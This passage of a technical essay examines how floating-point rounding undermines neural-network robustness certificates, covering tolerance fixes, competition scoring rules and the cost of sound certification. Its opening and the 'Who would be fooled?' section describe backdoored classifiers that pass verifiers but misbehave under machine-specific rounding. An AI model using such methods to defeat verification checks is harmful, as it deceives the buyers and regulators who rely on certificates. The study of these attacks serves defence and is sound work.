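In the triggering environment, the accuracy of one backdoored network fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. Random guessing among ten digits would get about 10% right, so rounding was triggering behaviour designed to give wrong answers. Szász and colleagues report that every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such attacks.

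The table also shows the main idea behind their theoretical result. With safe rounding, the interval in every row contains the exact sum, 2^53 + 2. But a verifier that adds in the last row's order gets an interval containing only that number, while a deployed network that adds in either of the other orders gets 2^53, which lies outside that interval.

So bounds computed in one order may not contain the result computed in another, even if the verifier has rounded every step safely. Szász and colleagues prove this for interval analysis and its variants. This limitation applies to JET, the solver by Tsao and Talbot that avoided the false answers on SAT ReLU. JET's intervals contain the exact result, but that alone doesn't guarantee that they contain what another machine will compute.

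There are far too many orders of addition for a verifier to try them all. Three numbers can be grouped in three ways and ten numbers in more than 34 million, and a neuron in the first layer of an MNIST network may add up 784. For this reason, Szász and colleagues argue that execution soundness is much harder to achieve than real-arithmetic soundness. A worst-case error bound that holds for any order, like Murray's, avoids the enumeration but can be very loose.

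Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the network's description, since a program specifies the order of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this by translating networks into C. The guarantee then depends on the deployed machine running that program. The handling of extremely small results can also vary. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces such results with zero in float32 and offers no supported way to turn this off. A network could presumably detect that too.

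In February 2026, Szász announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for different orders of addition. According to his slides, they are the only verifiers that can bound the outputs of these backdoors, and a paper was in preparation. The slides don't include running times. They also don't report how many ordinary images the verifiers certify, which matters because a verifier could catch every backdoor simply by rejecting every network.

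### Who would be fooled?

Jia and Rinard imagine a company that accepts an outside network because of its certificates, while Zombori and colleagues imagine a public authority that might one day require certificates before it approves an AI system. In both cases the supplier knows how the network will be checked and has a reason to make it pass. Using the large numbers found in these networks would then be no less plausible than any other kind of fraud.

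A company that supplies both the network and the software to run it can also pick the order of additions after certification, as Zombori and colleagues point out. Without that control, their attack would fail if the buyer's software added the 1 too early, because C would always be 0 and the backdoor would never turn on. Yao and colleagues mention a tool, FPRev, that works out the order in which a given combination of hardware and software adds numbers. An attacker might use it to learn the order in advance, and someone issuing certificates could use it to check that the deployed machine matches the one they verified.

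A dishonest supplier usually has easier options than exploiting rounding. A certificate for an MNIST image at an l∞ radius of 0.1 covers only changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. A backdoor that turns on when the corner pixel exceeds 0.5 would be outside the radius of every test image. The supplier could build it with ordinary weights, and all the certificates could still be true. The supplier needs rounding tricks only if the trigger is small enough to fall inside the radius or depends on the machine.

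Some machine-dependent backdoors are also easy to discover. If accuracy falls to 0.11% on the production machine, a few dozen test images will reveal it. A careful attacker would make the backdoor depend on both a particular machine and a rare input pattern, so that ordinary tests on either machine looked normal. Testing would then be unlikely to find the pattern, so a sound certificate for the production machine would be valuable.

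A developer who trains a network from scratch and certifies it for their own use doesn't face a dishonest supplier. But many developers start from weights that someone else has published, and further training won't necessarily remove a planted switch. If a developer certifies their own network to satisfy a regulator, the regulator has the same reasons for suspicion as a buyer.

### Could the same thing happen by accident?

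For a developer with no adversary, the remaining worry is that normal training or processing might produce large numbers that cancel. Some evidence suggests that training doesn't. Zombori and colleagues note that common methods penalise large weights, and that the randomness of training favours networks that tolerate small changes. When they changed every weight of the original MNIST network by up to 0.1%, its accuracy went from 98.11% to 98.10%, and the share of images with adversarial examples went from 4.38% to 4.37%. A network that relied on exact cancellation would be very unlikely to change so little. With changes of up to 1%, the original kept its accuracy, while the backdoored version's accuracy fell to 37%. The test covered only one small network, which was trained to be robust, but it takes little compute and any developer could repeat it.

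Pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller, has caused numerical trouble. Jia and Rinard cite a report that MIPVerify sometimes returned "not a number" for pruned networks. That failure is visible, unlike a false certificate, and it doesn't show that pruning had created large cancelling terms. They also cite reports that MIPVerify and an older verifier, Reluplex, occasionally gave incorrect results on large benchmarks that nobody had designed to fool them. Those results are closer to evidence that rounding can produce false certificates in practice, although an ordinary bug might have caused them.

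Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer digits. According to Szász's slides, accumulated numerical errors cause most of the accuracy loss in quantized models, but the slides give no measurements. Pythia-70M performed much worse when it calculated in bfloat16, which shows that rounding can badly damage a network nobody has tampered with. That damage is visible in the most basic test of quality, whereas Murray's networks are worrying because their accuracy stays normal.

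Layer merging is a more plausible route to accidental cancellation, because both verifiers and deployment software do it. Many networks contain batch normalisation, a step that subtracts a neuron's average value and divides by its typical variation. Software often merges this step into the layer before it. If a neuron's average is 1,000 times its variation, the merged layer subtracts one large number from another that is nearly equal and loses about three decimal digits of precision, which is a mild version of Murray's construction.

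Raw input data could have the same effect. A network that reads times as seconds since 1970 receives numbers around 1.7 billion, where float32 values are 128 apart, so it can't reliably distinguish times a minute apart. Developers usually rescale such data before training, partly for this reason. None of the studies discussed here reports a false certificate that arose in either way.

Murray's results suggest how large accidental errors would have to be before certificates were refuted. On MNIST, making the float32 rounding errors about a million times larger led to 24 refuted certificates out of 9,549. Losing three digits of precision, which makes the errors 1,000 times larger, would probably lead to very few. The 16-bit formats leave much less room for error. Float16's unit roundoff is about 8,000 times that of float32, and bfloat16's is about 65,000 times. If all the arithmetic ran in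 those formats, a further factor of roughly 120 for float16 or 15 for bfloat16 would bring the errors to the level in Murray's altered network. Keeping the running totals in float32 would reduce the errors, but a badly scaled layer could plausibly still raise them to that level by accident.

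## Is a small tolerance an acceptable fix?

Rounding errors in an ordinary float32 network are tiny compared with typical margins, so an obvious remedy is to allow a small tolerance for them. A user might verify a network at a radius of 0.1 but claim only 0.09999, or accept a certificate only when its certified lower bound is above 0.001. Neither requires analyzing the rounding. Whether such a tolerance is good enough depends on which errors it is meant to cover and on who chose the network.

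### Four kinds of tolerance

"Tolerance" can mean several different things. In the table, D is again the network's largest deviation within the radius, and E is the most that the verifier's own errors can inflate the certified lower bound B.

| Tolerance | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a smaller radius than the verified one | errors in measuring distance, and errors in the margin if the margin rises towards x | errors in the margin where the margin is flat |
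| Requiring B to exceed a threshold τ | any D and E that add up to no more than τ | anything larger |
| Tightening the solver's own tolerances | part of E | D |
| Verifying in float64 a network that runs in float32 | most of the rounding in the verifier's sums | D, and the solver's tolerances |

Slightly reducing the certified radius is a good fix for errors in distance. In Jin and colleagues' attack on linear classifiers, one successful change to an MNIST image differed in length from the certified radius only in the thirteenth decimal place. Rounding the radius down to 333.608 would have blocked it.

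A certificate can be false only if B is at most D + E. Requiring B to exceed a large enough threshold therefore rules out false certificates, but it is hard to know how large the threshold must be.

A solver's tolerance is the amount of error the solver is allowed to make, not a safety margin against error. According to Gurobi's *FeasibilityTol* and *IntFeasTol* documentation, users can tighten the defaults, 10^-6 for constraints and 10^-5 for integer variables, to 10^-9 but no further. Even the strictest settings allow errors about nine million times float64's unit roundoff.

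Gurobi's *OptimalityTol*, also 10^-6 by default, limits a solution's reduced costs, which are the rates at which the objective, here the margin, would still fall if one variable changed. The error in the reported minimum can therefore be much larger than 10^-6. If 1,000 variables could each still move by 1, the true minimum could in principle be 0.001 lower than reported.

Stricter settings can make the solver much slower. Too low a tolerance can also lead it to conclude falsely that a problem is infeasible (has no solution), according to AIMMS's *GUROBI General Feasibility*, part of the manual for modelling software that runs Gurobi. Some verifiers use the solver to search for an input whose margin is zero or less and treat "infeasible" as proof that none exists, so this error would give them a false certificate.

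Verifying in float64 instead of float32 makes the rounding errors in the verifier's own sums about 500 million times smaller, but it doesn't account for the rounding in a network that runs in float32. Jia and Rinard's brightness attack produced false certificates even though Gurobi already worked in float64.

### The engineering case

The case for a small tolerance has four premises, and each is at least partly true.

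One argument for a small tolerance is that rounding errors in trained networks are tiny. There is good evidence for this in float32. Across the large networks that Yao, Su and colleagues measured, the result of an operation typically differed by 10^-6 to 10^-5 between machines, so a threshold of 0.001 would be at least 100 times the typical difference. This is false for 16-bit formats. Neighbouring bfloat16 scores can be 1/8 apart, so a threshold of 0.001 would give no protection.

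Most inputs pass the check by a wide margin, as Murray found on three float32 image classifiers. This matters mainly because it means a small tolerance would remove few certificates. If certified lower bounds were spread evenly between 0 and 10, a threshold of 0.001 would remove one certificate in 10,000, and the ones removed would be those that rounding is most likely to make false.

Supporters can also point out that other uncertainties are much larger. Nobody derived the usual MNIST radius of 0.3 from how handwriting varies, and 0.29 or 0.31 would have worked as well. A camera that stores 8-bit images rounds every pixel by up to 1/510, or about 0.002. No sensible decision should depend on whether a misclassified image is 0.29999 or 0.30001 away from x.

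A small tolerance is usually an acceptable fix, but some problems have unusually small radii. Kaulen and colleagues describe MetaRoom, a benchmark from the annual verification competition that tests whether an image classifier tolerates slight camera movements, such as 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees. The permitted changes to each pixel may then be very small too, so whether a tolerance is small enough depends on the problem. The fix also depends on false certificates being wrong only near the edge of the radius, which isn't always the case.

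The last premise is that safety factors are normal practice. Engineers can't calculate every stress in a bridge, so they build it to carry several times its expected load. But they base that factor on measurements of how much loads and materials vary, and on a long record of failures. A tolerance of 0.001 chosen because it looks small has no such basis. The tolerance also has to hold against an attacker who searches for an input that defeats it, whereas nobody is choosing a bridge's loads to make it collapse.

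I think measurements would make the engineering case for a small tolerance convincing to a developer who trained a float32 network and wants to know how well it works on ordinary inputs.

 

But its conclusion is only that false certificates will be rare, whereas a certificate is supposed to rule them out.

### Where a fixed number fails

Jia and Rinard reject verifying at a radius of 0.1 and claiming 0.09999. They argue that no complete verifier then available offered any guarantee under floating-point arithmetic, and that on some networks the true radius might differ from the claimed one by much more than 0.00001. They conclude that "ad hoc patches or parameter tuning" can't solve the problem.

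Jia and Rinard didn't test the idea, but it would probably have worked quite well on their own trained networks. Suppose an image's smallest margin falls from 2 to 0 as the radius grows from 0 to 0.1. On average, the margin falls by 0.0002 for every 0.00001 of radius. If the rate near the edge is similar, claiming a radius of 0.09999 instead of 0.1 leaves a margin of at least 0.0002. That is about 70 times the 3 × 10^-6 they allowed for the verifier's numerical error. Their objection is strongest for networks that someone has designed to defeat the tolerance.

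Jin and colleagues write that it is easy to construct a linear classifier with adversarial examples inside the computed radius, even after subtracting a tolerance of 0.1. In their example, every input value is 3.3 × 10^9, every weight is 3.3 × 10^-9, and the bias is 3.3 × 10^9. As the number of dimensions grows towards 1,000, the error in the computed radius reaches about 1,000.

An error of 1,000 sounds enormous, but so is the radius. With 100 dimensions, the formula for a linear classifier gives

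R ≈ 3.3 × 10^9 ÷ (3.3 × 10^-9 × √100) = 10^17,

which is about three million times the length of the input itself. Float64 numbers of that size are 16 apart. Subtracting 0.1 therefore has no effect, because the result rounds straight back to the number it started from. The example doesn't suggest that the radius of an ordinary image classifier could be wrong by 0.1. It does show that an absolute tolerance means nothing until one knows the size of the numbers.

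A relative tolerance would fix this case. Reducing the radius by one part in a billion would subtract 10^8, far more than the error. But relative tolerances fail when large numbers cancel. Suppose w·x is exactly 1,000,000.04 and the bias is −1,000,000. Float32 numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so w·x rounds to 1,000,000.0625. The computed score is 0.0625 instead of 0.04, and the radius comes out 56% too large.

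### Scaling the scores

A threshold on the certified lower bound has a similar weakness, because a classifier's scores have no natural unit. Multiplying all the weights and biases of the last layer by 2^20 makes every score 2^20 times as large, so the highest score stays the highest and no decision changes. The multiplication changes only the exponents, so it adds no rounding error as long as the numbers stay within the format's range, and the deviation grows by the same factor as the scores.

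Take a certificate with a lower bound of 0.0000005 on a network whose margin can deviate by 0.000001, and apply a threshold of 0.001.

| | Original network | Last layer × 2^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified lower bound | 0.0000005 | 0.52 |
| Largest deviation | 0.000001 | 1.05 |
| Passes the threshold of 0.001 | no | yes |
| Rounding could make the certificate false | yes | yes |

The two networks make identical decisions and round identically in every digit, yet the threshold rejects one certificate and accepts the other. Conversely, dividing the last layer by 2^20 would shrink a margin of 2 to 0.0000019, and the threshold would reject a certificate that rounding could not have invalidated.

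Developers often divide a classifier's scores by a constant so that its probabilities match how often it is right, which makes a fixed threshold on the scores stricter or looser. An attacker can also scale the scores for this effect, as Jia and Rinard suggest for their constructed network.

A user could make the threshold relative, for example by requiring the lower bound to be at least a thousandth of the margin at x. Plain scaling would then make no difference. But Murray's network with the enlarged biases would also pass this test, because its deviation is far larger while its margins have hardly changed.

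The scaling problem is less serious when the outputs have a physical meaning. In another benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a network predicts how to run an electricity grid, and the verifier has to show that any violation of the grid's limits stays within an acceptable amount. An engineer can compare a rounding error with the excess power a line can carry, but has no such physical reference for a network's score for the digit 7.

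### A flat margin

One way to avoid the scaling problem is to claim a smaller radius, because distances between inputs don't depend on the size of the scores. This fix fails when the margin doesn't rise as the radius shrinks.

Suppose the true margin is 10^-7 at every point within a radius of 0.1, and rounding can move the computed margin by up to 10^-6 at any of them. A complete verifier correctly finds a minimum of 10^-7 and issues a certificate. The computed margin could nevertheless be as low as

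10^-7 − 10^-6 = −9 × 10^-7.

Reducing the claimed radius from 0.1 to 0.09999, 0.05 or even 0.001 leaves the minimum at 10^-7. The misclassified inputs could be right next to x. A threshold of 0.000002 on the lower bound would reject the certificate.

ReLU networks can have flat regions, where the relevant ReLUs are all inactive and the output doesn't change. The network that Jia and Rinard built to fool CROWN has a margin of exactly 10^-7 throughout the permitted region. A slightly smaller radius would probably still stop their attack, because rounding can activate the crucial neuron only near one corner of the region. To defeat a smaller radius, a designer would have to spread the rounding errors over the whole region, for example with large biases that cancel.

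With a Lipschitz certifier, the certified lower bound is the margin at x minus L·ε, so reducing the claimed radius by γ raises the bound by L·γ. In the flat example, an input can pass the check at radius 0.1 only if L is below 10^-6. Reducing the radius by 0.00001 then raises the bound by less than 10^-11, which is far smaller than the 10^-6 by which rounding could lower it.

The same calculation shows that a proof would need a much larger reduction than going from 0.1 to 0.09999, which is only 0.01%. Murray's worst-case allowance for rounding averages 0.08 times L·ε on EMNIST-ByClass and 1.09 times L·ε on CIFAR-10. To claim a radius of 0.3 on EMNIST-ByClass, a user would have to verify at roughly 0.32. To claim 0.141 on CIFAR-10, they would have to verify at roughly 0.29, more than twice the claimed radius. These figures are rough because they use averages.

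### From assumption to proof

A threshold τ on the certified lower bound turns into a proof when

τ ≥ D + E.

Any certificate with B above τ then holds for the network as executed. For a smaller radius, the reduction must provably raise the lower bound by at least D + E. A Lipschitz constant can establish this, but a single answer from a complete verifier can't.

Anyone who proposes a tolerance has to justify it for a particular network, input region and platform, because altered biases, larger inputs or a switch to float16 can each make the rounding error much larger.

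A fixed number is still possible. Pixels lie between 0 and 1, so no MNIST image can be longer than √784 = 28, and no CIFAR-10 image longer than √3,072, or about 55. A developer could calculate D once for the longest possible image and use it for every image, as long as the altered images must also have pixels in that range. CIFAR-10 images have an average length of about 29, and the error is roughly proportional to the length, so this allowance would be about twice what an average image needs. It would apply only to one network and one kind of arithmetic. A developer who copied it to another network would be assuming, without having checked, that it was large enough.

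E must be chosen just as carefully. If the verifier relies on a solver with a tolerance of 10^-6, it would be a mistake to set E to 10^-6 as well, because small violations of many constraints can add up and later layers can magnify them.

### Measured tolerances

A developer can also set the tolerance by measuring the rounding error, which is a middle option between guessing and proving a worst-case bound. The simplest way is to run the network on many images in both float32 and float64, find the largest difference in any margin, and multiply it by a safety factor of, say, 100. This takes little computing time and would immediately expose a network like Murray's altered ones.

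If the largest rounding deviation among 10,000 randomly chosen images is 0.00001, then with 95% confidence at most about 3 in 10,000 similar images have a larger one. This is useful for ordinary inputs, but a certificate covers every point within the radius, and an attacker doesn't choose points at random. Rounding errors vary irregularly even between nearby points, so a neighbour of x can have a larger deviation than the one measured at x. Testing 10,000 ordinary images would also miss a backdoor that only a rare pattern triggers.

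Jia and Rinard allow for the verifier's error with a measured tolerance, but they use it to speed up an attack. A badly chosen tolerance would only slow the attack or make it miss an adversarial example, whereas in a certificate it could make the result false.

Murray found a way to use measurements without giving up the proof. His method runs the network at x in float32 and in float64, which can represent the float32 weights exactly, and compares the values in the last hidden layer. The float64 values aren't exact either, but their worst-case error is so small that it hardly matters. By the triangle inequality,

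float32 deviation at x ≤ measured difference + worst-case float64 deviation.

If the measured difference is 0.000002 and the float64 bound is 0.000000001, the float32 deviation in that layer can't exceed 0.000002001. Another formula converts this into a limit on the error in the margin.

This covers only x, and no one can measure every point around it. For the other points, Murray measures how large the values in each layer are at x, then adds the most that any change within the radius could increase them, plus the float64 error. The sum is an upper limit on the size of the values anywhere within the radius, and it is usually much lower than a limit computed from the weights alone. Rounding errors grow with the values being rounded, so this also lowers the limit on D.

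Unlike a safety factor, this method assumes nothing about untested inputs. The measurement at x only determines the exact margin there, and Murray's allowance covers the other points mathematically. Because that allowance holds for any order of additions, a different machine may add in another order. The allowance does assume that the machine rounds each operation in the standard way, in the same format.

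### How the verification competition changed its rules

The annual competition has had to make this choice publicly, though for counterexamples rather than certificates. In 2025 the organisers noticed for the first time that rounding could make the same input give different outputs on different hardware, so a counterexample that worked on the machine that ran the tool might fail on the organisers' machine.

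Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results. In the first, a counterexample counted only if it met every condition when the organisers ran it. In the second, it could miss a condition by up to 10^-6. The official ranking used no tolerance.

| Tool | Score, no tolerance | Score, 10^-6 | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
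| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

The tolerance raised the number of wrong answers from 62 to 495 and made NNV and nnenum swap places in the ranking. For every tool, the increase in wrong answers equals the drop in credited "unsat" answers, while credited "sat" answers stay the same. So the tolerance turned 433 "unsat" answers from correct to incorrect. Each one lowered its tool's score by 160 points, the 10 it had earned plus a penalty of 150. α,β-CROWN's score rose even though its own answers did not change, because the organisers score each tool relative to the best one on each benchmark.

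SobolBox, which relies on sampling and doesn't prove its answers, accounts for 382 of the 433. The other 51 came from NNV, CORA, NeuralSAT and PyRAT, and make up just under 1% of the "unsat" answers credited to the tools other than SobolBox. That is a surprisingly large share to depend on a tolerance of a millionth. Some may come from problems like SAT ReLU, whose solutions lie exactly on the boundary. They also aren't necessarily false certificates. A counterexample that narrowly fails on the organisers' machine might be real but hidden by rounding, or it might not be a counterexample at all, and accepting both doesn't show which it is.

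Ladner and colleagues explain in the 2026 report that a tolerance on the constraints changes the question. Suppose every pixel may change by up to 0.1, and the network first makes a mistake when one changes by 0.1000005. The correct answer is "unsat", but a tolerance of 10^-6 on the input changes it to "sat". One tool could prove the original property while another submitted the mistake at 0.1000005, and the organisers would have grounds to call both answers correct.

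The 2026 rules therefore treat inputs and outputs differently. The submitted input must satisfy its constraints exactly, which is reasonable because a tool can check the limits on each pixel with almost no rounding and move any value outside them back within range. The organisers then run the network in a fixed software environment and sort the outputs.

| Result of the reference run | Points for the "sat" answer | Can it make another tool's "unsat" wrong? |
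|---|---|---|
| Violates the property exactly | 10 | yes |
| Misses by no more than 10^-4 | 10 | no |
| Misses by more than 10^-4 | penalty | no |

The middle category protects a tool that found a real counterexample near the boundary but computed the outputs slightly differently. Since such a result can't count against any other tool, the organisers could allow a tolerance 100 times as large as the one they tried in 2025. However, if one tool answers "unsat" and another submits a near miss, each gets the full 10 points even though their answers contradict each other, and the rule doesn't establish which was right.

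The 10^-4 tolerance is also the same for every benchmark, whether the outputs are class scores, turn advice for aircraft or violations of a power grid's limits. Multiplying a network's last layer by 2^20 could move a near miss out of the middle category and get its finder penalized. This flaw is acceptable for scoring a contest, and a fixed number has the advantage that everyone knows it beforehand.

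A verifier can protect its "unsat" answers by using a tolerance in the opposite direction. It can prove that no pixel change up to 0.100001 brings the margin down to 0.0001, rather than that no change up to 0.1 brings it down to zero. This is harder to prove, so the verifier will sometimes fail where it would otherwise have succeeded. But if the proof is correct, a counterexample that misses the original conditions by 10^-6 can't contradict it. Rounding in the reference run can't contradict it either, as long as it changes the margin by less than 0.0001.

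## What does it cost to account for rounding soundly?

Guessing a tolerance avoids having to prove how large the rounding errors can be. Guessing is hard to justify if proving a bound loses few certificates and takes little computing time. Murray measured both for Lipschitz certification on six float32 networks, three that Tobler and colleagues had trained to be certifiable and three that he trained himself.

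### A check with two allowances

The ordinary Lipschitz check passes an input x if its margin is larger than L·ε. Murray's check also subtracts two allowances for rounding, and passes x if, for every competing class,

margin computed at x − L·ε − A₁ − A₂ > 0.

A₁ is a proven limit on the deviation at x, and A₂ is a proven limit on the deviation at every input within ε of x. The check needs both because L describes only the exact network. The margin computed at x may be too high by up to A₁, the exact margin can fall by up to L·ε between x and x′, and the margin computed at x′ may be too low by up to A₂.

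In the example from the first section, the margin was 2.0 and L·ε was 1.5, leaving a slack of 0.5. On the EMNIST-ByClass network, the two allowances together average 0.08 times L·ε. That would be 0.12 here, so the input would still pass. On CIFAR-10, they average 1.09 times L·ε, which would be about 1.6, so the same input would fail.

To calculate the allowances, the certifier first adds ε to the length of x, which gives a length that no input within the radius can exceed. It multiplies this by the first layer's spectral norm and adds the length of the layer's bias vector to get a bound on the size of the layer's values. That bound limits the next layer's rounding error. The certifier repeats this for each layer, carrying the accumulated error forward.

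The error bound no longer holds if a number exceeds the format's maximum (about 3.4 × 10^38 in float32), because the computer then replaces it with infinity. Before using the bound for a layer, the certifier therefore checks that no product or sum in the layer can get that large for any input within the radius. All six networks passed this check comfortably in float32.

Underestimating a spectral norm makes the check unsound. Tobler and colleagues computed upper bounds with exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray uses the same method, Gram iteration, but does the time-consuming multiplications in float64 and adds a proven allowance for their rounding.

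Gram iteration starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This norm is easy to compute and never lower than the spectral norm, but for a 512 × 512 matrix it can be up to √512, or about 23, times too high. Multiplying the matrix by its own transpose squares the spectral norm. After 12 such rounds, the method takes the Frobenius norm of the result and then its 4,096th root, which shrinks a factor of 23 to less than 1.001. The calculation now takes 19.5 seconds for the whole CIFAR-10 network, and a developer has to do it only once.

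### How many certificates the allowances remove

The certifier has three modes, all of which give proofs. The standard mode uses only worst-case limits, while the other two use the float64 measurements described in the previous section. The second mode measures the deviation at x, which replaces most of A₁ with a much smaller number. The third also measures how large the values in each layer are, which tightens A₂ and the rest of A₁.

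The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each version certifies. The first results column is for the ordinary check, which ignores rounding in the network.

| Network | Radius (l2) | Real arithmetic | Standard mode | Deviation measured at x | Layer sizes measured too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.62 | 95.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.80 | 82.98 |
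| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.59 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 75.80 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS-1024 | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 78.21 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 30.14 | 32.95 |

EMNIST-Balanced has 47 classes of handwritten characters, and HIGGS-1024 is the particle-physics classifier with layers of 1,024 neurons.

On five of the six networks, a proof that covers rounding loses 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points in the standard mode, and at most about 1.5 points with both kinds of measurement. A developer who can accept that loss has little reason to guess about rounding instead. On CIFAR-10, the standard mode loses more than half of the certificates, and measurement recovers about half of those.

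Measuring the deviation at x can at most roughly halve the total allowance, because A₁ and A₂ are nearly equal when the radius is small compared with the length of the input, as it is here, and nobody can measure the deviation at every point A₂ has to cover. On HIGGS-1024, measuring the layer sizes helped more than measuring the deviation. The worst-case limit assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can, but actual values usually grow much less.

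The computing time is small. On a laptop, the standard mode takes 2 to 8 milliseconds per input and the third mode takes 5 to 16 milliseconds. At those speeds, certifying all 500,000 HIGGS test inputs takes a little over half an hour in the standard mode and about two hours in the third mode.

### Why CIFAR-10 loses so much

The EMNIST-ByClass network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network but loses only 1.16 points. The main difference is again that CIFAR-10 images have much larger norms relative to the radius.

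Network size has some effect. Murray trained four HIGGS networks that differed only in layer width. Going from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer raised the standard mode's loss from 0.42 to 5.93 points on a sample of 10,000 inputs. With both kinds of measurement, the loss never exceeded 1.4 points. These are small networks, and the results don't show how quickly the loss would grow in networks with hundreds of layers.

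The CIFAR-10 network was also hard to certify even before accounting for rounding. Attacks found adversarial examples within the radius for 33.4% of the test images. Another 20.5% had neither a known adversarial example nor a certificate, even in real arithmetic. Many of those images may be robust, in which case the Lipschitz constant L is far too high for this network. A tighter constant would leave more slack to cover the same rounding allowance. Murray's proof accepts any constant that is valid within the radius, so a developer could compute a tighter one for each input, though this would take longer.

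### Lost certificates and false ones

At least 1,405 of the 2,722 CIFAR-10 certificates that the standard mode withdraws are true, because the third mode issues them and any certificate it issues holds for the float32 network. By the same reasoning, at least 15 of the 24 certificates withdrawn on MNIST are true, and at least 24,300 of the 30,600 on HIGGS-1024. Murray's attacks found no false certificates among ordinary test images on the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 networks, so most of the remaining certificates are probably true as well.

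The certifier rejects the certificates known to be false. For each of the three image networks, it rejected all 30 of the counterexamples Murray had found in float32 and all 30 in float64. It also rejected the float16 counterexamples and the false certificates on the networks with enlarged biases, but these rejections are weaker evidence of its accuracy because it certifies nothing in those cases.

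The main drawback of accounting for rounding soundly is losing true certificates. This may matter little when comparing networks, but a system that rejects every input it can't certify would needlessly reject many CIFAR-10 images.

### Float64 is free and float16 is out of reach

When the network runs in float64, the check certifies the same inputs as in real arithmetic, because the allowances for rounding are far smaller than the slack of any test input. Anyone who has a small network and strictly needs certificates could deploy it in float64, which doubles the memory for the weights compared with float32. The check still has to include the allowance, since Murray found float64 counterexamples at tiny radii.

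In float16, the check certifies no inputs on any of the networks, in any mode. The certifier rejects a network if the number of inputs to any layer times the unit roundoff is 1 or more. This product is 1.5 for CIFAR-10, so the certifier rejects those networks. For MNIST, the product is 0.38 in the first layer and the bound is valid, but the bound grows so much over the later layers that no margin is large enough.

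That result is about the worst case. Float16 networks often classify well, and their actual rounding errors are usually much smaller than the bound. But this method can't prove that a particular float16 certificate is true, so a developer who wants one has to rely on measurements and accept the risk that it is false.

Keeping the running totals in float32 and rounding only the finished sums to float16 would reduce the worst-case factor for the first layer on MNIST from 0.38 to roughly 0.0005. Murray's certifier doesn't support this yet.

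### Why GPUPoly loses more

ERAN, a set of verification tools from ETH Zürich, includes GPUPoly, which runs the bound-propagation method DeepPoly on graphics processors. According to Murray, ERAN is the only other publicly available verifier that accounts for rounding in the network and has worked on networks of this size.

DeepPoly bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the neurons in the previous layer. To find a neuron's range, it rewrites these functions in terms of earlier neurons, one layer at a time, until they depend only on the input. Each step is a matrix multiplication. GPUPoly accounts for the network's rounding by slightly widening the result of every product in these multiplications.

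The next table compares the two tools by the percentage of test images that are both certified and correctly classified. The Lipschitz column for float32 uses the mode with both kinds of measurement.

| Network | Lipschitz check, real arithmetic | Lipschitz check, float32 | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32, modified | GPUPoly, own float32 mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
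| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |

GPUPoly's own float32 mode does its analysis in float32, so it has to allow for the verifier's rounding as well as the network's. To measure only the effect of the network's rounding, Murray modified GPUPoly to do the analysis in float64 while widening each product by the amount that float32 rounding requires.

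Tool developers don't usually alter the tools they compare theirs with, but these changes favor GPUPoly. The modified version doesn't account for float32 rounding in the additions, so it isn't sound, and a sound version of the same analysis would certify no more. Even so, the modified version loses most of its certificates on Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST-Balanced and CIFAR-10.

Murray attributes the difference to where each tool adds its allowance for rounding. His check subtracts one amount from the margin, and the rounding errors it covers grow from layer to layer with the spectral norm. GPUPoly widens products into intervals, whose widths can't cancel because each layer multiplies them by the absolute values of its weights.

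The difference multiplies with each layer. For a 128 × 128 matrix of random +1s and −1s, the spectral norm is about 23. Without the minus signs it is 128, or 5.7 times as large. Over seven such layers, an interval could grow about 185,000 times more than an error limited by the ordinary spectral norm. Trained weights aren't random, so the real factor will differ, but the example shows how a tiny widening of each product can end up larger than the margin.

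Most of the certificates that GPUPoly lost on two of the networks were true. GPUPoly measures distance in the l∞ norm, and Murray chose its radius so that its region lies inside the l2 region that his check covers. Any image that passes his float32 check is therefore robust in GPUPoly's smaller region. Comparing the percentages shows that at least two thirds of the certificates that the modified GPUPoly lost on Fashion-MNIST were true, as were about three quarters of those it lost on EMNIST-Balanced.

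The comparison is biased in the other direction, because all five networks were trained to have small Lipschitz constants. On a normally trained network, L would probably be so large that a Lipschitz check would certify very little even in real arithmetic, and GPUPoly might do better. The results show that sound certification in float32 can have low overhead for networks designed for it, but this may not hold for other networks.

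Murray's check was also 11 to 26 times faster than GPUPoly with both kinds of measurement, including the time to compute the norms, even though it ran on a laptop and GPUPoly ran on a data-center graphics processor.

### Safe rounding in the verifier

PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, uses safe rounding to make its bounds sound for real arithmetic (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*). These bounds don't account for what a particular machine computes when it runs the network.

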